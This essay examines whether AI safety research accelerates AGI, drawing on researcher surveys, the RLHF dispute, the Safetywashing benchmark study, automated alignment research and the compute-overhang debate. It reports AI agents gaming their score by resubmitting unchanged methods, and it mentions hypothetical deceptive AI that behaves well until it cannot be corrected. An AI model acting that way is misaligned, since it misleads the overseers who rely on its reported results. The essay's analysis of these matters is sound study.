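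A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, which avoids suggesting answers: "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers told "a very different story" from the fixation on existential threats that it attributes to some computer scientists. But the answers cover only each researcher's greatest worry, so someone who answers "misinformation" may also think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

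### What researchers do

Safety researchers risk nothing by saying in an anonymous survey that AI should slow down, so critics often look at what they do instead. Many of them work for the companies building AGI. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part in AE Studio's survey, and some may have been among the two thirds of respondents who seemed to favour slowing or pausing. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* observes that many AI researchers worry about the race towards AGI but continue to advance the research.

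Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios.

An AI researcher's choice of employer is poor evidence of how soon she wants AGI, because it has little effect on how fast the world builds it. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, which works well when the choice determines what they get, as when a shopper buys apples instead of pears. Suppose 1,000 researchers at a company would all like everyone to stop for a year, but each believes the company would replace her within a month if she left alone. They may all stay, and an observer who knew only where they worked couldn't distinguish them from researchers who wanted AGI immediately.

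The same proposal suggests a way round this problem. Researchers, rather than their companies, would pledge to pause AI development on certain conditions, for example that 600 colleagues had also signed. A researcher who was willing to stop with others but not alone could then sign without giving up her job for nothing. The number of signatures would be better evidence of what researchers want than a survey or a list of employers, because signers might have to give up their jobs. People who wanted to stop might still refuse to sign if they thought rival companies would carry on.

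The employees' letter of July 2026 was less demanding. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it asked only for tools to slow AI development if necessary. The signatures therefore show that these employees want the option of a slowdown, but not that they want one now. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 people who had signed when it appeared worked at companies building frontier models. Signing by name takes more courage than filling in a form, although it can't have been very risky at Anthropic, where the chief executive also signed. The views of colleagues who didn't sign can't be reliably inferred from the letter, since some may have disagreed and others may never have seen it.

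Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice, since people who leave give up a large salary and any influence they had over the company. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of weak safety standards and of risking people's lives, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. He said their leaders secretly feared what they were building but carried on. The same article describes a more general complaint that company heads who call for a slowdown could stop their own work but don't.

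That complaint is stronger against a chief executive than against an employee, because a chief executive can slow at least one company by himself. Anthropic did postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was short, but it is some evidence that Amodei meant what he said.

Even a resignation can be hard to interpret. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic shows that he cared how his employer treated safety, but it doesn't show that he wanted AGI to arrive later. Reporters are also more likely to cover a resignation than a safety researcher who considers leaving but decides she can do more good by staying. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, for example, noted that several chief executives began calling for a slowdown soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned.

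People's actions are clearer evidence of what they want when only one wish would explain them. Mechanize's founders say they want to automate all work, and they built a company to help do it. MIRI's staff say they want a halt, and they spend their time drafting a treaty and campaigning for it. It is harder to infer what safety researchers at the leading companies want. They may want AGI soon, want a careful company to reach it first, or want everyone to stop but see no way to bring that about. It would help to know whether they act against their employer's interests, for example by supporting a law that would delay its next model.

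AE Studio released its respondents' anonymised answers, and many respondents had told it where they worked. If the released data includes their employers, anyone could also check whether safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were less keen on a slowdown than researchers at nonprofits. If the company staff were just as keen, it would be harder to argue that they joined to get AGI sooner.

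## Whether safety research speeds up AI development

Safety researchers may be speeding up the development of AGI even if they want it to arrive later. A method that stops a chatbot from insulting people also makes the chatbot easier to sell, and the sales help pay for the next model. Some people in the field think it has brought AGI closer in this and several other ways, and a few suspect it has done more harm than good.

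### Safety gained and time lost

Suppose that AGI will arrive in 120 months, but that researchers need 130 months to learn how to make it safe. Safety would then come ten months too late. A project that brings safety forward by *s* months and AGI forward by *a* months changes the delay to:

(130 − *s*) − (120 − *a*) = 10 − (*s* − *a*)

The project therefore helps only if *s* is greater than *a*. The two projects in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

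| | A tool that detects when a model is lying | A training method that makes a model follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Brings safety forward by (*s*) | 6 months | 1 month |
| Brings AGI forward by (*a*) | 1 month | 3 months |
| Safety arrives after | 124 months | 129 months |
| AGI arrives after | 119 months | 117 months |
| Safety is late by | 5 months | 12 months |

The training method makes real progress on safety and still leaves the world two months worse off than if nobody had invented it.

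Nobody has measured *s* or *a* for any real project. Measuring *a* requires knowing when AGI would arrive with the project and without it, but researchers can observe only one of those outcomes, and thousands of other people working on AI also affect it. Measuring *s* is harder still, because researchers disagree about what it would take to make AGI safe and so can't say how much closer a particular result has brought them. They can show by experiment that a method makes a model more honest, but they can't convert that improvement into months of progress towards safe AGI.

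Arguments about the field's effects therefore rely on history, rough guesses and a few indirect measurements.

### Training on human feedback

The best-documented dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Without this or similar training, a language model mostly continues whatever text a user types, so it may respond to a request for a soup recipe with a list of other questions about soup. OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

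Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended this work two months after ChatGPT came out. He thinks the simplest plausible plans for alignment all involve people judging an AI's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and training it to do what they judge to be good. He expects the basic version to run into trouble with powerful AI, because some actions look good but aren't, and a deceptive system might behave well until nobody could correct it. But he argues that researchers could hardly study those failures before the basic version existed. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He considered starting with simulated feedback, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to start with feedback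 from real people.

He thought the work had not sped AI up much, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so human feedback added little to companies' income at the time, and because someone else would eventually have developed it. He also argued that safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI and are not trying to accelerate it, so their accidental contributions should normally be a small share of progress. He guessed "wildly" that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

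Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of that effect to human feedback.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the amount of money than about its effect. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that. He estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka thought money attracted by ChatGPT would go towards AGI more directly than most AI spending does,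 and he worried about a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft would make a huge difference. Both estimates are guesses by people who know the field well, not results from a model that others could check.

Much of the dispute depends on how well ChatGPT would have done without human feedback. Christiano thought a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how much AI had improved since 2020. He thought they would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out.

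OpenAI had sold two versions of an earlier model, one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and one trained to copy its own highest-rated answers. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the first was only modestly better. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI may have changed other things between versions, including the training data.

Habryka's best evidence came a few weeks later, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, was hostile to some users. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after human feedback, and he called the result "economically unviable". If he was right, human feedback made the difference between a product that companies could sell and one that they couldn't. But this is only one product, and Habryka was guessing from outside Microsoft how it was trained.

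Another commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* saw a contradiction in Christiano's defence. If others would have invented the method anyway, his work did no good, and if they wouldn't have, it sped AI up. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. His reply is right, but it weakens his own argument that others would have developed the method anyway. If a product team would have developed human feedback two years later, his work brought both the method's safety benefits and its sales forward by two years. The fact that someone else would have done the work reduces both the acceleration and the safety benefit, and doesn't show which is larger.

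Christiano's other reply does bear on which is larger. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have AI systems that are close to being dangerous, because only those systems will show the faults that matter. In 2018 few people worked on AI risk and they had no such systems to study, so losing a month then meant losing much less safety research than losing a month in 2027 would. The formula above gives every month equal weight, so on this view it exaggerates the harm done by early work that sped AI up.

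### Founding, funding and staffing the companies

One participant in the same discussion thought the better case against the field was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models at all. He thought human feedback was the wrong thing to argue about.

Safety researchers also helped start the companies that train AI models. According to *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), safety was a stated reason for founding OpenAI, and researchers who thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough left to found Anthropic. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that AI safety was a large part of his motivation. Some of the companies' early funding also came from the AI safety community. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

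McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR AI, a nonprofit research organisation, between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them, among other things, what mistakes the field had made.

| View | Interviewees who expressed it |
|---|---|
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
| The field is too cosy with these companies | 3 |
| It is a mistake to call for a pause in AI development | 3 |
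| A pause would be good | 1 |

Many of the other interviewees never discussed these subjects, so they didn't necessarily disagree. McLean chose people partly for their variety of opinion and partly because he could reach them. Nobody from MIRI was available, and its staff would probably have added more critics of the companies and supporters of a pause. The interviews are good evidence that the field was divided, but not of how many people were on each side.

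Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, compared the situation to the three biggest oil companies having been founded by people who were extremely worried about climate change. He said anyone who learned that might think something was going wrong. The comparison leaves out the AI companies' main defence, which is that a careful developer may be able to make a less dangerous product, whereas burning oil releases carbon dioxide whoever sells it. Filan thought it was hard to tell whether people do more good by working inside such companies or by pressuring them from outside.

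Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, went further and said of the field that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Jamie Bernardi was more positive about OpenAI. He thought its wide release of models had given people experience of AI and brought it to politicians' attention. MIRI's history supports his view, since MIRI moved into policy work partly because the public listened to its warnings after ChatGPT. That attention belongs on the *s* side of the calculation, even though ChatGPT also attracted investors.

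It is hard to say how much slower AI would have developed without these companies. In the LessWrong discussion, Christiano pointed out that ordinary researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Alec Radford at OpenAI then had the idea of training transformers to predict huge amounts of text, which also had nothing to do with alignment. But OpenAI was founded partly out of concern about safety, so Radford's work is evidence for both sides. Christiano also mentioned that Google at first chose not to build much larger language models. Without OpenAI, Google might have held off for longer.

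The companies' founders hoped to add more to *s* than to *a* by being careful and setting an example. That benefit depends on what the companies do later, when competition is fiercer. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause, which is a reason to expect less of that benefit.

Safety staff at these companies may also find it harder to judge whether the companies do good. Three of McLean's interviewees worried that such researchers have an incentive to want their employer to win, and that contracts limit what they can say about that employer, sometimes for life.

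Some researchers have kept their results secret to avoid speeding up AI. MIRI, for example, withheld some of its work. Ajeya Cotra told McLean that she thought this had gone too far, because secret research gets little criticism from people with other views and is probably worse as a result. Secrecy may therefore reduce *s* as well as *a*.

### Alignment as something companies can sell

The physicist Michael Nielsen believes that what happened with human feedback will happen again with each new alignment technique. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls alignment a form of "market-supplied safety". Customers, governments and journalists object to AI that is rude, unreliable or disobedient, so companies have good commercial reasons to pay for research that fixes these problems. The research makes their products more acceptable, so the companies earn more and build more powerful AI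 sooner.

An alignment researcher could argue that the added safety justifies faster AI development, but Nielsen also thinks this safety is worth less than it seems. He believes the main danger is the power that superintelligence will give to whoever uses it, and that this danger remains even if every system obeys its owner.

Nielsen gives the example of a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A well-aligned AI would refuse, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining a freely available model for a few hundred dollars made it far more helpful with such requests. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want AI without the usual restrictions, and they can use much the same training techniques to get it. Nielsen therefore expects that after one company builds an aligned AI, other people will build unaligned or hostile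 ones.

Some protections that would help in that world, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and building institutions that can govern powerful AI, won't come from companies because nobody can make much money from them. Nielsen suggests researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society, especially its governments and defences. He thinks the second kind is nearly always better. He also believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

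Many readers took him to mean that nobody should align superintelligence. He replied that alignment may well be necessary but is not the goal. A swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics may need stronger arms, but if she only lifts weights, she will eventually swim more slowly.

Two parts of Nielsen's case are open to doubt. First, humanity has coped with nearly all earlier technologies by responding to problems as they appeared, and aligned AI could help it do so again. Nielsen accepts that this usually works, but he doubts that institutions could adapt fast enough. Second, a misaligned AI might not need a new weapon to kill people. If AI systems already ran the power stations, farms and factories, they could stop supplying what people need. Control would then matter much more than he allows, and *s* would be larger.

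Nielsen's evidence that alignment speeds AI up comes mainly from ChatGPT, so it is no stronger than the evidence in the dispute between Christiano and Habryka. His argument also does not apply to all safety research. For example, a researcher who shows that a new model can help somebody make nerve gas gives her company a reason to delay the model without improving it as a product. The argument is strongest against work whose results customers would notice. Most researchers in AE Studio's survey saw no need to avoid such work.

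### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure ability

Some work labelled safety research may be capabilities research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by checking whether the AI models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the most capable ones.

They took 26 chatbots and their scores on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and arranged the scores in a grid, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component, or *PC*₁. Each model's general ability was its score on that combination:

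capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)*ᵢ*

This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the chatbots' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by ability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% means that they are unrelated, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

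| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used to study how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | The model doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | The model gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
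| Discrim-Eval | The model treats groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | The model refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just tell users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | The model lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The four benchmarks at the top of the table are therefore at least as closely tied to general ability as a typical ability test. Around half of the safety benchmarks examined had this problem.

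Their example of calibration shows how this can arise. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always gives 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.09 because it is more accurate. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

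A larger model will probably score higher on TruthfulQA, and the company that trained it can present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They say it can also happen when researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to win a grant, or when outsiders assume that everything a safety team publishes is about safety. Such work can have a very small *s*, because the property it studies would have improved anyway as models became more capable. It still adds as much to *a* as any other capabilities research.

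The correlations don't show how common such work is, or that safety researchers have made any model more capable. They compare finished models, and mostly show that greater ability raises many safety scores. A safety team's method might raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model better at mathematics. The models are also old. Meta released Llama 3 70B, one of the most capable, in April 2024, and the pattern may be different for the models of 2026.

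Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, which tries to reason from distant dangers to present research problems, is a counterproductive guide. Their results partly support this, since theorists were often wrong about which benchmarks measure something separate from ability. But they left out areas with no established benchmark, so they could not test the theory's main concern, how AI much cleverer than people would behave.

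The results at the bottom of the table are more encouraging for safety researchers. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. Research that reduces these problems is unlikely to be capabilities research by accident, and ordinary progress in capabilities won't solve them.

### Automated alignment research

By 2026 companies were using AI to do some safety research, which could greatly increase both *s* and *a*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for this use of AI in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps people build more capable AI, and in the other, AI helps people make AI safe. He most fears a world in which the first loop runs quickly while safety still depends on a few slow human researchers. He therefore wants developers to aim for AI that can safely do alignment research at least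 as well as the best human experts.

The capabilities loop is easier to start than the safety loop. Much capabilities research is what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, in which a researcher changes something and a computer can check whether a test score improves. Some alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at judging. The rest is closer to philosophy, which people have to assess by thinking about it, and that has led to agreement much less often. An AI company could therefore automate most of its capabilities research before it could trust AI with the hardest parts of alignment.

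Carlsmith's partial answer is that automated researchers could begin with the experimental work, including experiments on how to check work that nobody can yet check. Other industries also need ways to judge work that is hard to judge, so companies will put money into the problem. He still thinks developers will have to hold back capabilities, because even tireless AI researchers need time. He also lists the risk of advancing capabilities as a practical worry about his plan.

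Anthropic has tested the easier part. In April, it asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether models that were already helping to build their successors could help alignment researchers in the same way. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported an experiment on ten known faults, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to tricks that get round safety rules.

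Five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, received a score and began again. The agents could see one another's results. The score was a geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so it was zero if any one of them did not improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 0% on a third would score 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give 53%. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

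For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

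The experiment shows that AI can now do useful safety research when a good benchmark exists. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also cheated in 39 of about 1,600 recorded attempts, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

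The same system could plausibly speed up capabilities research. It repeats a cycle of searching, proposing, training and scoring. A company could score the results on programming tests instead of deception benchmarks and leave most of the cycle unchanged. Anthropic has published the code, so other companies could try this too. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented the work as an early look at AI that trains AI, which is a fair description of the method, though not of its purpose.

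If alignment took less time, companies might also release models sooner. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to perfect safety scores on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It used a little over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its normal procedure. If that result held for alignment in general, a company could use the time saved to run more safety tests or to start selling the model earlier.

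The additional *a* may still be small. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in general, and any company that wants a system for raising test scores has good reason to build one even without a safety team's help. Safety researchers may have more to gain, because there are fewer of them and their time is scarcer. This makes automated alignment research a better bet than human feedback was in 2017, at least for faults that a benchmark can detect. It would be a worse bet if companies treated good scores on those ten faults as proof that a model was safe.

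### Whether building sooner could be safer

All the arguments so far depend on the assumption that bringing AGI forward is bad for safety. Some researchers think that faster progress now can make progress less sudden later, because it leaves less of an "overhang", their term for unused computing power that somebody could exploit.

For example, suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year. If companies train a new model each year, each one uses twice as much as the last, and people can study each model's faults before the next arrives. Suppose instead that governments forbid larger models for five years, while factories keep making chips and the available computing power keeps doubling. The first model after the ban could use 32 times as much computing power as the last one before it, and several new dangers might appear at once.

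Christiano uses a version of this argument to defend his work on human feedback. He argues that if researchers had avoided making AI useful, people would have underestimated it for longer, spent less on it, and then rushed to invest when they discovered what it could do. He would rather see transformative AI arrive when training it costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because few companies could suddenly spend $100 billion instead. He thinks such effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding human feedback.

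The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who told McLean that calls for a pause were a mistake, argues that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models, make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely when it ended, and drive capabilities research to places with looser rules.

The size of the jump depends on how fast the available computing power grows during the pause. A ban on training larger models would reduce AI companies' demand for chips, so factories would make fewer. If computing power doubled only every two years during the five-year ban, the jump at the end would be just under sixfold instead of 32-fold. Progress now can also create the overhang it is supposed to use up, because investors pay for more chips when AI products succeed. Governments could reduce the jump further by ending the ban in stages, for instance by doubling the permitted size of a training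 run every six months.

A sudden jump may not need spare chips. METR says that faster growth in computing power did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If better software can produce a jump by itself, using up the spare chips early gives much less protection than it seemed to in 2023.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts made the opposite case in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She argued that people worried about AI had spent years on difficult technical plans while hardly considering whether to slow it down. Many of them assumed that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, but she listed many that people have held back, including human cloning, nuclear power and much medical research. American regulators, for example, blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for about three decades, although the bacteria killed around half a million people a year.

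That example shows that restraint is possible but does not show that it is wise, since the delay probably cost many lives. Grace argued for restraint with AI because the technology might kill everyone, including the people who build it, in which case a country would gain nothing by winning the race. She also pointed out that slowing down does not require a worldwide ban, since a researcher can help a little by not spending her career making AI more capable.

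In terms of the formula, Grace wants projects with a negative *a*. A measure that delays AGI by six months gives safety researchers six more months, even if it teaches them nothing. The overhang argument implies that some of that time will be lost when progress catches up. If faster progress later cancelled 80% of the delay, researchers would keep about five weeks. That would still be a gain, unless progress caught up so suddenly that they could not use the time.
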